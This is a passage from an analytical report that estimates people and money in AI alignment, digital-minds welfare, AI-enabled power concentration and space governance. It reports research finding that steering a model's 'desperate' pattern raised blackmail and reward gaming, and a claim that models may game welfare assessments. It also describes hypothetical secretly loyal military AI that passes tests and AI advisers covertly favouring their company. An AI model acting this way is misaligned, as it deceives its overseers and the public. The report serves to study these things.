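A tally that mixes funders with research organisations also counts some money twice. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) among the sources of FAR.AI's 2025 commitments. Adding FAR.AI's $30 million to the funders' totals would count much of it again. SFF's list shows $919,000 for FAR.AI, but $719,000 of that is a matching pledge, so part of the money may never be paid.

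A donor's money can also be counted twice before any grant is made. In 2025 Coefficient Giving directed more than $200 million across all its causes from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, according to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*. If one of those donors also publishes its gifts, or if Longview advised on one of them, two organisations could report the same gift in good faith.

Counting every dollar at the same point, either where it starts or where it's spent, avoids double-counting. For the AI safety total, regranting matters little. The bulletin lists five smaller funds that depend partly or wholly on other donors: Lightcone Commons, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact and the Long-Term Future Fund. Together they account for about $43 million, under 3% of the roughly $1.8 billion forecast from all funders. Mistaking a three-year commitment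 for one year's spending changes the total much more.

### A low and a high total for alignment

Estimating alignment funding requires converting commitments into yearly spending and then separating out the share for alignment. For Coefficient Giving, the low estimate assumes that grants last three years and start, on average, halfway through a year. In 2026, the foundation would then spend a sixth of its 2026 commitments, a third each of those from 2025 and 2024, and a sixth of the $46 million from 2023, for a total of about $350 million. If 32% of that goes to alignment, as in the 2024 analysis, alignment gets $110 million. The high estimate assumes that grants last two years and start at once, which gives $675 million for 2026. If 78% of that goes to alignment, as in the grants that the foundation named, alignment gets about $525 million.

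The other five funders in the table expect to give $750 million between them. The low estimate assumes that a sixth of this goes to technical alignment, as at the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and that recipients spend half of that money within the year. The high estimate assumes that a third goes to technical alignment and that recipients spend it all within the year. For public programmes, the low estimate spreads the Alignment Project's funding over two years and adds McAleese's $1 million for universities. The high estimate counts all of the project's funding in a single year and adds his upper figure of $64 million, which also has to cover the AI Security Institute's own alignment research.

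| Source | Low, 2026 | High, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $110M | $525M |
| Other philanthropy | $60M | $250M |
| Public programmes, including private gifts to the Alignment Project | $20M | $100M |
| AI companies' own staff | $45M | $220M |
| Total | $235M | about $1.1B |

Nearly half the gap between the totals comes from Coefficient Giving, mostly because nobody outside the foundation knows what share of its money goes to alignment. The same method gives a total of about $100 million to $530 million for 2025. The other five funders gave only $135 million that year, and the Alignment Project hadn't yet awarded its first grants.

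The earlier projection of 575 alignment FTEs for 2026 gives a rough check on these totals. The low total is about $410,000 per FTE, which is plausible for technical staff with some computing. The high total is $1.9 million per FTE, which is hard to believe unless the experiments are very expensive. At $1.2 million per person, the high total would require about 900 people, close to the top of the range for the number of alignment researchers. Spending in 2026 is therefore more likely to be in the lower half of the range, unless the companies are putting large amounts of computing into alignment. The low total will probably be too low for 2027, because much of the money committed in August will not be spent on salaries until then.

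## The moral status and welfare of digital minds

A digital mind is an AI system or a simulated brain that might matter morally for its own sake. Nobody knows whether any existing system qualifies, and philosophers disagree about what would make one qualify. 80,000 Hours' *Understanding the moral status of digital minds* discusses the main properties that might. A conscious system has experiences, such as seeing a colour. A sentient one has experiences that feel good or bad, such as pain. An agent has goals and acts on them, and some philosophers think agents could have moral status even if they experienced nothing. 80,000 Hours finds sentience the most plausible basis for moral status.

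If people deny moral status to AI systems that have it, they could force a vast number of beings into servitude or suffering without noticing. They might also grant it to systems that lack it, and so waste resources on machines that can't benefit or free a dangerous system out of misplaced kindness. Alignment wouldn't settle the matter, because a system could do exactly what its designers intend and still, on many moral views, suffer an injustice. The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza worry about "cheerful servants", AI systems designed to seem happy with their oppression.

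Most experts doubt that today's AI systems are conscious, but far fewer rule out consciousness in later ones. In a 2020 survey of more than 1,000 philosophers, which 80,000 Hours cites, fewer than 1% said some AI systems of the time were conscious. Nearly 40% leaned towards thinking some future systems would be, and about 27% leaned against it.

### What the work consists of

Some researchers test AI systems against theories of consciousness. In 2023 Patrick Butlin and 18 co-authors listed the properties that a conscious system should have according to each of the leading scientific theories. Global workspace theory, for example, holds that an animal has conscious states when its specialised systems, such as sight and memory, share information through a common workspace. Someone applying the theory to a chatbot would look for a part of the network that shares information in this way. Butlin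 and his co-authors concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with the right properties.

Tests for AI consciousness can't be more reliable than the theories behind them, and a system may pass under one theory and fail under another. *Functional Emotions and the Pope's Encyclical on AI*, the June 2026 issue of a newsletter on digital minds, describes a survey of these tests by the philosopher David Chalmers. He argues that none of them can settle whether an AI is conscious, and that the evidence for and against is currently weak.

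Other researchers study how models behave. The best-known group is Eleos AI, a non-profit in Berkeley that works on the possible welfare of AI systems. The MATS training programme's page on Eleos's chief scientist, *Dillon Plunkett*, lists open questions such as when a model's stated preferences differ from its choices. If a model rates writing poems and fixing code as equally pleasant but picks the code nine times out of ten when free to choose, a researcher has to decide whether to trust its ratings, its choices or neither.

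Anthropic now does a version of this before releasing a model. By June 2026 it had published welfare assessments for at least four releases, and for Claude Mythos Preview it brought in Eleos and a clinical psychiatrist as outside reviewers. The assessment described the model as the "most psychologically settled" that Anthropic had trained. Will and colleagues report an objection from the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. In a later assessment, measurements of the model's internal states indicated that it was markedly happier once it realised that the welfare team was asking. Mowshowitz takes this as a sign that models are learning to do well on the assessments, which would make their answers poor evidence of whether they are content.

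Interpretability research partly avoids this problem by examining the network's internals instead of relying on the model's answers. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's interpretability team found 171 internal patterns, which it calls emotion vectors, that correspond to emotions and affect the model's behavior. Artificially strengthening the "desperate" pattern made the model more likely to blackmail someone or game its reward, and strengthening "calm" made it less likely to do so.

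This shows that the patterns cause behaviour, which a questionnaire couldn't show. It doesn't show that the model feels anything, since a thermostat also has an internal state that causes it to act, and the team doesn't claim that it does. The team suggests that helping a model handle emotionally charged situations in a healthy way could make it more reliable, which is advice about safety as much as welfare. So the same experiment could be counted as alignment research or as work on digital minds.

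The rest of the work concerns what people should do while the scientific question stays open. Birnbaum's *Laying Some Cause-Prioritization Groundwork for Digital Minds* (2026) lists measures for AI companies, such as letting a model leave a conversation, preserving the weights of old models, and deciding how a model should answer when users ask whether it is conscious. Lawyers and social scientists study how governments and the public might respond. In its *Request for Proposals* (2026), Longview Philanthropy asked for work on outside auditors, citizens' assemblies and "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to act if certain evidence appears. The Sentience Institute, a think tank, runs experiments on public attitudes. One of its recent papers found that people give more moral consideration to an AI they see as sentient than to one they see as autonomous.

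### The estimate of 2024

80,000 Hours made the first widely used estimate of the field's size. As of early 2024, it knew of "maybe only a few dozen people" working on the issue with a focus on the most impactful questions, and of little dedicated funding. The estimate was an impression from people who followed the subject closely and was not based on a list of names.

The phrase about impactful questions narrows the estimate considerably, and 80,000 Hours says in the same sentence that many academic fields study related issues. *Mapping the Field of Artificial Consciousness*, a directory compiled by the British charity PRISM, covers 12 academic institutes. Perhaps four of them, at Cambridge, Oxford, the London School of Economics and New York University (NYU), have groups working mainly on the moral side of the question. The other eight mostly study consciousness itself, largely in humans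 and animals. They include the Sussex Centre for Consciousness Science, which has deputy directors for informatics, psychology, philosophy and medicine, and a laboratory at University College London that studies how people become aware of their own thoughts.

PRISM names 17 people at those eight institutes, counting the neuroscientist Anil Seth once although he appears at two, but these are only the leading figures. A survey of people at the annual conference of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness, another of 80,000 Hours' sources, gives a better sense of the field's size. It had 166 respondents, and many consciousness researchers would have missed the conference that year or not answered the survey. The total is likely well into the hundreds, even without the philosophers of mind who never go to scientific conferences.

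These scholars matter for the count because the people assessing AI systems depend on their work. Butlin and his co-authors could look for a global workspace in a chatbot only because psychologists and neuroscientists had spent decades developing the theory. If that theory were wrong, much of their analysis would fail too. A laboratory that refutes a theory of consciousness could therefore do more for digital minds than another assessment of a chatbot, even if nobody there studies AI.

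The broad field covers some questions less than others, though. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview*, zdgroff (2026), a grant-maker at the philanthropic adviser Longview, notes that even philosophers have written far less about what makes an experience good or bad than about consciousness. A broad count would therefore still be small for the first question, which may matter more for an AI's welfare. A system that experiences colours but never enjoys or dislikes anything would be conscious, yet it is hard to see how anyone could treat it badly.

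### A narrow count for 2026

A current narrow count has to combine several lists. The count below starts from the people named in PRISM's directory and in Will and colleagues' newsletter. The low estimate counts each person as one FTE if their organisation works mainly on digital minds and as half an FTE otherwise, because many also teach, study animals or advise on other problems. The high estimate assumes that everyone named works on digital minds full time and that the lists omit one colleague for each of them.

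| Group | People named | Low, FTE | High, FTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eleos AI | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| NYU Center for Mind, Ethics, and Policy | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rethink Priorities (its Worldview Investigations Team) | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Sentience Institute | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Cambridge, Oxford and the London School of Economics | 6 | 3 | 12 |
| Five smaller groups | 5 | 4 | 10 |
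| Total | 28 | 20 | 61 |

Some entries involve more guesswork than others. The directory gives only a co-founder for the Sentience Institute, so the table adds two people who co-wrote more than one of its selected papers. For Google DeepMind, it counts the two people who wrote a recent paper on the politics of AI consciousness. Anthropic's row is an exception to the rule because neither list names anyone working on welfare there. Longview Philanthropy says both companies have hired people to work on these questions in the past year, which supports at least one FTE at Anthropic. The high figure of five allows for the work behind at least four published assessments.

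The smaller groups are PRISM itself, Reciprocal Research, the Sentient AI Protection and Advocacy Network, Sentient Futures and Longview. The first three count as dedicated organisations, and the other two count at half weight. Nearly half of the gap between the two totals comes from Rethink Priorities and the three British universities, where staff most often divide their time.

In January 2026, after attending Eleos's conference on AI consciousness and welfare, Birnbaum guessed that likely fewer than 50 people worked on the subject full time, which falls within this range. The conference drew about 150 people, but he noted that far fewer of them worked on the subject full time. Part-time programmes account for some of the difference. Associates at the Future Impact Group, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers, work at least eight hours a week. If ten associates working eight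 hours a week attended a conference, they would add ten to its headcount but only two FTEs to the field.

The field is growing. Eleos was advertising for research scientists and a head of operations in June 2026, and Digital Minds Newsletter's *The Vatican, AI Legal Personhood, and Claude's Constitution* described growing momentum at events early in the year. By the estimates in the previous sections, about 575 FTEs work on technical alignment in 2026, which is 9 to 29 times as many as work on digital minds.

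Birnbaum makes the gap look larger by comparing his figure of fewer than 50 with "a few thousand" full-time AI safety researchers. McAleese counted about 1,100 FTEs in September 2025, nearly half of them in policy, governance and advocacy. If "a few thousand" means 3,000, the ratio is at least 60 to one. With McAleese's total, it is at least 22 to one, which is still a large gap.

### The money

The funding figures for digital minds are few, and they measure different things.

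| Source | Date | Amount | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Endowment for NYU's programme on mind, ethics and policy | May 2024 | $6 million | Capital |
| Longview's Digital Sentience Fund | After its 2025 call | About $2.5 million | Approved projects still without money |
| Longview's call for project grants | Closed July 2026 | $50,000 to $2 million each | Expected size of a typical first grant |
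| Longview's research fellowships | Closed July 2026 | $55,000 to $150,000 a year each | Salary or stipend |

EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* lists the $6 million endowment. An endowment normally pays out only a small part of its value each year. At 4% or 5%, this one would provide $240,000 to $300,000 a year, enough for two or three researchers. Counting the full $6 million as one year's funding would therefore overstate the endowment's yearly contribution about twentyfold.

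Longview Philanthropy's *Digital Sentience Fund* describes the $2.5 million as the cost of projects that Longview had vetted and would support if donors came forward, so the figure measures how much more money the field could have used. The projects came out of a consortium that Longview launched in May 2025 with two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. Longview's *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work* invited applications for applied projects, research fellowships and career changes. The Navigation Fund has since passed its part to the Astera Institute, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

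Macroscopic's spending on AI welfare is hard to separate out. EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists AI welfare as one of three areas that shared the funder's roughly $30 million of grants in 2025. A tenth of that would be about $3 million, but there is no strong reason to prefer a tenth to a twentieth or a third.

Since the grants don't add up to a yearly total, staff costs are a better guide. For the low estimate, the 18 FTEs outside the companies cost $100,000 each, which is 80,000 Hours' standard conversion. The one at Anthropic costs $600,000 and the one at Google DeepMind $400,000, as in the earlier estimate for alignment:

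(18 × $100,000) + $600,000 + $400,000 = $2.8 million a year

For the high estimate, the 52 FTEs outside the companies cost $150,000 each, the top of Longview's fellowship range:

(52 × $150,000) + (5 × $600,000) + (4 × $400,000) = $12.4 million a year

Birnbaum's guess that funding is "probably in the low millions" fits the lower part of this range. The low total for alignment in 2026, $235 million, is about 19 times the high estimate for digital minds and 84 times the low one. The gap in money is wider than the gap in people mainly because philosophers cost less than machine learning engineers and rarely need much computing power. Spending per FTE is at least $410,000 for alignment, compared with $140,000 to $200,000 for digital minds.

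One large round of grants could change these figures. Six projects at the top of Longview's range would cost $12 million, about the high estimate of the whole field's annual spending. However, Longview described the small number of people working on the topic as the main bottleneck in its 2026 call, and the career fellowships exist to bring in more of them.

### Whether AI consciousness is the right question

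So far the count has treated everyone who studies AI consciousness as working on the same problem. Futerman (March 2025) questioned this in *Gideon Futerman's Quick takes*. He wanted less work on whether systems like today's could be sentient and more on a future in which most of the beings that matter morally are digital. Researchers would study which ways of governing such a world would make it go well, and which of them require people to act before superintelligence arrives. As far as he could tell, nobody was really working out the practical steps.

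Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied that people don't usually call this digital minds work. He would call it trying to secure better futures by means other than preventing AI takeover, human power grabs or extinction. In his view, it concerns digital beings only because most of the future's value probably lies with them. He also doubted that much of that value would be in AI systems built to do useful work, rather than in beings that someone creates because their lives are good. If he is right, researchers who find out whether a chatbot suffers will learn little about the minds that will matter most.

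Bradford Saad, a philosopher at Oxford, agreed with Futerman that such research is needed but treated it as part of the field, under the name digital minds "macrostrategy". He was about to supervise part-time fellows working on it.

The manager of Longview's Digital Sentience Fund has discussed a similar point with another critic. The manager said he shares the long-run goal and works backwards from a good future in which AI hasn't taken over. But the lawyers, engineers and policy researchers needed for that goal barely exist yet, so he thinks it's important to recruit fairly broadly. A funder can choose to train lawyers or neuroscientists and can suggest topics, but the people it trains then pursue what interests them. He also thinks decisions about digital beings will probably need to draw on a mature science of AI minds. This only partly reassured the critic, who feared that broad recruitment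 would mostly attract people who want to know whether AIs are conscious and never think about the distant future. The critic put the value of broad recruitment at about zero.

They disagree mostly about how long the effects of early choices last. Birnbaum reports a suggestion by the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen that factory farming may persist because it became entrenched before people thought hard about it. If customs about AI become entrenched in the same way, a company's decision this decade to let models leave abusive conversations could shape how people treat digital beings for a very long time. Research on today's systems would then also serve Futerman's purpose.

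There are also reasons to expect present research to lose its value. People who speak kindly of AI now may stop when it threatens their jobs, and opinions formed in 2026 will then count for little. If aligned AGI arrives first, it may also do the research faster and better than any philosopher. Birnbaum replies that people would still need to judge whether to trust its answer, and may be unable to do so unless they have worked on the problem themselves. This is probably the best reason to expect present research to keep some of its value, but it is a stronger reason to have a modest number of people who understand the arguments than to build a large field.

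The two views give very different counts. The fund's manager has given a rough breakdown of the grants he oversees or advises on. About half went to building the field, and perhaps 10% of that concerned the role of AI minds in society. About 40% went to research, and perhaps 25% of that concerned the same thing. Together these come to 15% of the money:

(50% × 10%) + (40% × 25%) = 5% + 10% = 15%

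If people's time is divided in the same proportions as the grants, only three to nine of the 20 to 61 FTEs work on the role of AI minds in society. This is the nearest available measure of Futerman's subject. The breakdown is approximate and predates the 2026 call, in which Longview gave more weight to how society should respond. Under Greenblatt's labels, these people would belong to a separate category of work on better futures, alongside those who study value lock-in, leaving only research on consciousness and welfare in this one.

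Counting some interpretability research would raise the estimate for digital minds. McAleese's list has 122 FTEs working on interpretability. If they spent a tenth of their time on questions like the one about emotion vectors, the digital minds count would rise by about 12 FTEs. That time is already included in the alignment total, so a fair comparison would have to subtract it from alignment before adding it to digital minds.

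| What counts as work on digital minds | Size |
| --- | --- |
| Only the role of AI minds in society | 3 to 9 FTE |
| Consciousness, welfare and treatment of AI systems | 20 to 61 FTE |
| The same, plus a tenth of interpretability research | 32 to 73 FTE |
| Everyone who studies consciousness | At least 166 people |

The last row is a minimum, since it is based on respondents at a single conference. Even so, alignment's 575 FTEs are only about three and a half times that number, but at least 60 times the number of people in the first row.

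## AI-enabled concentration of power

AI could let a small group gain unchecked control over everyone else. Alignment wouldn't prevent this and might make it easier, because the group would need AI systems that reliably do what it wants. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, by Rose Hadshar of Forethought, is the main overview and describes three routes to such control, which could reinforce one another.

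On the first route, a group uses AI to seize an existing institution, for example in a military coup. Ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana, and a small force can succeed if the rest of the army stays out of it. Mature democracies almost never have coups, but Hadshar thinks military AI could change that. A head of state could have military AI systems trained to obey him instead of the law. An AI company could make them secretly loyal to its chief executive, so that they still pass every test. Someone could also hack many of them at once.

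The second route is economic. The world spends about $50 trillion a year on human labour, roughly half of its GDP. If one company briefly had the only AI able to do most of that work, it could collect a large share of that money. If its government then came to depend on the company's taxes, it would have less reason to care about its citizens, because it would no longer need their work. In an extreme case, one country or company could become richer than the rest of the world combined.

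The third route is what Hadshar calls epistemic interference, where most people lose the ability to see what is happening and act together against it. AI advisers might subtly favour the companies that built them, or events might move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Hadshar doubts that this would be enough by itself to concentrate power. It is also the least studied route. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post about the overview, she reports "surprisingly little analysis" of how it would happen or how to stop it.

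The post also lists disagreements that affect any count. People differ on whether they worry about a single ruler or a ruling class of thousands, and on whether they mostly fear the head of an AI company or a head of state. Someone who fears a president will want to count constitutional lawyers, while someone who fears a chief executive may care more about auditors inside the companies.

### The $4 million programme

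Hadshar knew of "a few dozen people at a handful of organisations" working to reduce the risk, and fewer who did so full time. She names six organisations, but her figure for the number of people is an impression, as is 80,000 Hours' estimate for digital minds. As of September 2025, she knew of only one public grant round, worth $4 million, although more money was available privately.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded in 2014 that works on large-scale risks from technology, ran that round. Its call for proposals, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, had review dates in July and October 2024 and offered between $1 million and $4 million in total, so the $4 million is a maximum. The institute chose 13 projects and lists the funds as allocated.

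The projects vary widely. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the newsroom CalMatters are investigating how AI companies gain political influence. Mila, a research institute, is testing defences against AI that manipulates discussions before elections. The Center for AI Safety is using its grant to invite research on safeguards that are hard to remove from openly available models. This work mainly concerns misuse.

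Three projects come closest to the problem Hadshar describes. One is building an index of how AI helps governments become more authoritarian, and another is reviewing the laws on AI-enabled mass surveillance. The third, by Formation Research, forecasts how power structures could become permanent. Future of Life Institute's *Formation Research* lists a grant of $80,300 for this work, less than the $100,000 a year that 80,000 Hours allows for one full-time worker.

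OpenMined received a much larger grant of $1,661,750, according to the Future of Life Institute's *OpenMined Foundation*. That is more than three times the top of the range that the call had told applicants to expect. OpenMined is building a system that lets publishers keep control of their data and charge AI companies for each query, which could give publishers more bargaining power but would do little to stop a coup. Its grant leaves at most $2.34 million for the other 12 projects. The call allowed projects to last up to three years, so even the full $4 million could come to only $1.3 million a year.

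The mixture arises because the institute's definition covers corporate monopolies and control of the media as well as political authority. Hadshar's figure is therefore a fair estimate of the public grant money that had gone to AI and power by September 2025, but it overstates how much had gone to preventing a small group from taking over.

### Funding since September 2025

More money has since become available. Forethought's *Expression of interest (power concentration)*, which closed in February 2026, offered contracts, seed funding and introductions to donors. A grant-maker at Coefficient Giving, commenting on Hadshar's post, invited people with plans in this area to apply for money to change careers. The grant-maker expected "rough going for the first 50 people" and hoped that ten times as many would be doing useful work on the risk by 2027.

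The largest new source of funding is probably Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, which closed on 2 July 2026. It covered twelve areas, including ways to detect secret loyalties, AI agents that refuse to break the law, and oversight of governments' own use of AI. Longview expected typical first grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year, lasting 6 to 18 months. Proposals had to address extreme concentration of power enabled by AI, so general work on AI safety or existing inequality didn't qualify.

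Longview also offered career funding, typically for about three months, so a recipient who then returns to a law faculty adds only a quarter of an FTE to that year's total.

### A narrow count

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar, is probably the best-known work on the subject. Forethought published it in April 2025. The abstract in Forethought's *Our research* describes three ways AI makes a coup easier. Leaders can replace staff with AI loyal only to them, build secret loyalties into AI, or keep the most capable systems to themselves.

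Forethought has 14 people on its team, nine of them researchers. Davidson and Hadshar are among them, but Finnveden isn't. A third member, Stefan Torges, has since written about how to check governments' use of AI in the army and police, partly to prevent coups. None of the three can be counted with much confidence as working full-time on this problem. Davidson's page on Forethought's website, for example, also lists papers on the character of AI systems, moral public goods and the speed of an intelligence explosion.

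Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) planned for 12.93 FTE and $4.1 million in 2026, or 16.02 FTE and $5.1 million if it raised more. Both come to about $320,000 per FTE. The plans also cover space governance, deals with AI systems and the design of AI character, so only part of the staff counts here. The twelve papers at the top of Forethought's list give a rough idea of the share. One is mainly about preventing abuses of power. Two more touch on it, one on how AI should behave when its instructions conflict with other aims and the other on whether the first country or company to industrialise space could shut out the rest. This suggests a range from about one FTE (a twelfth of the smaller staff) to four (a quarter of the larger). The estimate could miss some work, because Forethought also planned to advise AI companies on safeguards and to coordinate other groups, which may not produce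 papers.

Hadshar lists five other organisations: Redwood Research, the Institute for Law & AI, Apollo Research, the Future of Life Institute and the Future of Life Foundation. They have worked on the problem in the past or shown interest in it, so some may have nobody on it now. The low estimate below allows half an FTE for each organisation, and the high estimate allows three, the number of people identified at Forethought. For the Future of Life Institute's projects, the low estimate includes only the three closest to the problem, at half an FTE each, and the high estimate includes all 13, at one FTE each.

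Hadshar also recommends following Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, whose *The Intelligence Curse* is about governments that no longer need their citizens' labour. The last entry is the Longview programme officer who announced the 2026 call in *New RFP on extreme power concentration*. Each of the three counts as half an FTE in the low estimate and one in the high estimate. In the head count, each organisation or project whose staff can't be separated out counts as one person.

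| Group | People | Low, FTE | High, FTE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forethought | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Five other organisations on Hadshar's list | 5 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Projects funded by the Future of Life Institute | 13 | 1.5 | 13 |
| Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Longview's programme officer | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Total | 24 | 6.5 | 35 |

The head count of 24 is at the low end of "a few dozen". It may count one person twice, since the Institute for Law & AI is on Hadshar's list and is also a partner in one of the funded projects. It leaves out anyone at an AI company or in government, because none of these lists covers them. It also leaves out researchers who work on gradual disempowerment, which this report treats as a separate problem. The low figure is probably too low, because it would mean that the average person on the list spends about a quarter of their time on the problem, and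 Hadshar knew of at least some who worked on it full time.

Alignment has an estimated 575 FTEs in 2026, 16 to 88 times as many as AI-enabled concentration of power. The range for digital minds, 20 to 61 FTEs, is somewhat higher than for concentration of power, but the two overlap enough that either field could be larger.

Staff costs again give a better yearly figure for money than the grants do. The low estimate uses 80,000 Hours' $100,000 per FTE, and the high one uses Forethought's average cost:

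6.5 × $100,000 = $650,000 a year

35 × $317,000 = about $11 million a year

The low total for alignment, $235 million, is about 21 times the high estimate of spending on AI-enabled concentration of power and 360 times the low one. But Longview's call could change the comparison within a year. Ten grants of $1 million a year would roughly double the high estimate and, at Forethought's costs, pay for about 30 people. Longview doesn't appear to have published a list of recipients yet, so its grants aren't in the table, and the gap, measured in late 2025, may already be out of date.

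### Antitrust, constitutional law and work on corruption

People have long tried to stop others from gaining too much power. Competition authorities block mergers, constitutional lawyers defend the limits on a president, and campaigners trace political donations. Hadshar says that much of what governments, courts, universities and civil society do contributes to this broad effort. Counting everyone involved would give many thousands of people, so the more important question is how much of their work would still help if AI caused the concentration of power.

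Hadshar's overview includes an invented scenario. In 2029 an AI company called Apex finds a way to automate AI research. Fearing China, the US government puts all American AI development under a secret council. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's AI advisers. In 2032 the president proposes blocking a merger between Apex and another AI company, Paradox, that would put 60% of the computing power for American AI under one owner. The AI advisers, which secretly favour Apex, warn of economic collapse, and the proposal fails.

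A competition lawyer would oppose the merger, an anti-corruption group would object to executives helping to oversee their own company, and a constitutional lawyer would question the secrecy. But none of them would normally know how to find a hidden loyalty in an AI model. If they asked one of the two companies' models for advice, it might persuade them to drop the case. Antitrust law is also weaker against a company that wins by having a better product, and an intelligence explosion could create a monopoly that way.

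Constitutional safeguards are also weaker once an automated army replaces soldiers who could refuse an unlawful order. Legal expertise would still be useful, since engineers who want AI to obey the law need lawyers to tell them what it requires in hard cases, such as when a model receives an order that looks valid but that a court would probably strike down later. Constitutional lawyers can contribute directly by working on these cases, even if they haven't thought about AI before.

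The two funders differ on what counts as dedicated work. The Future of Life Institute discouraged projects that only strengthened existing safeguards against concentrated power. Longview Philanthropy accepts defences that aren't specific to AI if the applicant can explain how they reduce the risk from AI, because many checks and balances work against any kind of power grab. A project to make judges harder to dismiss could therefore count as dedicated work for Longview but not for the institute.

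Longview also notes that most of its twelve areas already have active research communities. Older professions plausibly cover about seven of them: watching governments and companies, overseeing officials, controlling autonomous weapons, limiting surveillance, managing economic change, informing citizens and deciding where data centres go. The rest exist mainly because of AI. Even in the seven, some of the older work may not address AI-enabled concentration of power. An expert on drones, for example, may spend a career on the laws of war without asking who could order all of an army's drones to attack parliament.

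The clearest figure for the size of a neighbouring field comes from philanthropy. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announced a joint commitment by a group of foundations, 125 times the maximum funding of the Future of Life Institute's programme. The group has awarded much less than it committed. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists $500,000 each for the Center for Democracy and Technology, which defends civil liberties, and the Council on Foreign Relations, which works on AI policy.

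In Siegel Endowment's *Who Controls AI?*, the head of another funder says these grants change who makes decisions about AI. But they also cover labour, climate and other present-day harms of AI, so perhaps only part of the $18 million helps prevent an extreme concentration of power. If that part were a tenth, which is a guess, it would add $1.8 million, more than the $1.3 million or so that the Future of Life Institute's programme would pay out each year if it spread $4 million over three years. A hundredth would add only $180,000.

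Individual grants raise the same problem. Ford Foundation's *Core support for the Center for Economic Liberty and Law* (2025) records $900,000 over two years for Columbia University to study how law shapes private economic power in the United States. This is traditional competition work and belongs in the broad count. Ford Foundation's *General support for research on diagnosing the harms* (2025) is harder to classify. It records $367,500 over one year for the AI Now Institute to study "unaccountable and concentrated power within the tech industry". That stated purpose is closer to AI-enabled concentration of power than OpenMined's payment system for publishers is, yet Hadshar's $4 million count includes OpenMined's grant but not this one.

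## Governance of outer space

AI could bring the resources of space within reach sooner than most governments expect. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill gives two reasons to worry about this. First, less than a billionth of the Sun's power reaches Earth, so a country or company that put enough solar panels in space could in principle collect a billion times as much energy as Earth receives from the Sun. It could then outgrow its rivals without attacking anyone, which would make a temporary lead in technology permanent. Second, almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie beyond the Solar System, and how people divide them could shape the future for a very long time.

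The division could also happen quickly. Moorhouse describes small, very fast probes that build settlements from blueprints and then copy themselves. If someone launched many of them at once, they might settle most of the places that will ever be settled, and nobody on Earth could easily call them back. Moorhouse thinks this is most likely if advanced AI speeds up technology. Alignment wouldn't prevent it, because an obedient AI would build the probes for whoever asked first.

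### The figure of 400 to 500 people

The usual head count comes from *Space governance*, an 80,000 Hours profile (Moorhouse, 2022). According to the profile, 400 to 500 people seem to work directly on space governance. Fewer than five research it from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to effects on the distant future, and their combined work may equal that of one full-time person at most.

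According to a footnote, the larger figure includes academic research, corporate strategic foresight, and national and international space governance agencies. The footnote doesn't give names, sources or a rule for deciding who belongs in each category, so readers can't repeat the count and can only check whether the total is plausible. In the table below, the seven institutes and the 40 countries come from the profile, and everything else is a guess.

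| Group | Assumption | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Think tanks and legal institutes | 7 named in the profile, 15 people each | 105 |
| Universities | 50 that teach space law, 2 specialists each | 100 |
| Governments | 40 signatories of the US-led Artemis Accords, 3 officials each | 120 |
| Companies | 25 with a policy team, 2 people each | 50 |
| Total | | 375 |

This is close to 400, but assuming ten officials per country would raise the total to 655. The total also depends heavily on who counts as working "directly" on the subject. An official who licenses satellite radio frequencies helps govern space but may never think about who owns the Moon. The profile's figure is therefore believable as an order of magnitude, but not as a more precise estimate.

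The date of the head count is also unclear. The profile now includes satellite numbers from mid-2025, but a footnote still lists Moorhouse as working at the Future of Humanity Institute, which closed in 2024. The head count may therefore be more than four years old.

"450 against one" overstates the gap, because 450 is a head count of researchers, officials and company staff, while one is the number of full-time-equivalent researchers. By head count, the comparison is 450 against at most four, which is still a ratio of more than 100 to one. The fairest comparison would leave out the officials and company staff, but nobody has published how many of the 450 are researchers.

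### The small field since 2022

Moorhouse also brought together the first group of people in effective altruism who were interested in space, and two organisations followed within months. In July 2022, Kaleagasi and Zilgalvis wrote in *Announcing the Center for Space Governance* that they would focus on long-term questions, and they invited fellows to join them from August to October. The centre probably never had two full-time founders, since Kaleagasi's forum profile also lists international affairs at Columbia University and a fellowship at Schmidt Futures.

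The Space Futures Initiative began that September with three directors. It planned a research agenda, discussion groups at Harvard and MIT, and support for academic projects. An early commenter doubted that space governance could become truly important before AGI. A member of the initiative largely agreed about concrete regulations, but replied that the initiative was mostly interested in which technologies, norms and values might shape space after AGI.

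The Future Fund, the philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded some of this work at first. In mid-2022 it reported 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million (Future Fund, 2022). Seven of them, worth less than $1 million in total, were for space governance, while 76, worth $20 million, were for AI. AI received at least 20 times as much money and about 11 times as many grants. The same funder sorted both sets of grants, so the comparison is more consistent than most.

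The fund had hoped for more interesting proposals on space than it got, which suggests that a shortage of people, as well as money, kept the field small. The evidence is limited because the open call lasted only three weeks. A reader pointed out that this gave outsiders with full-time jobs little time to develop a good idea.

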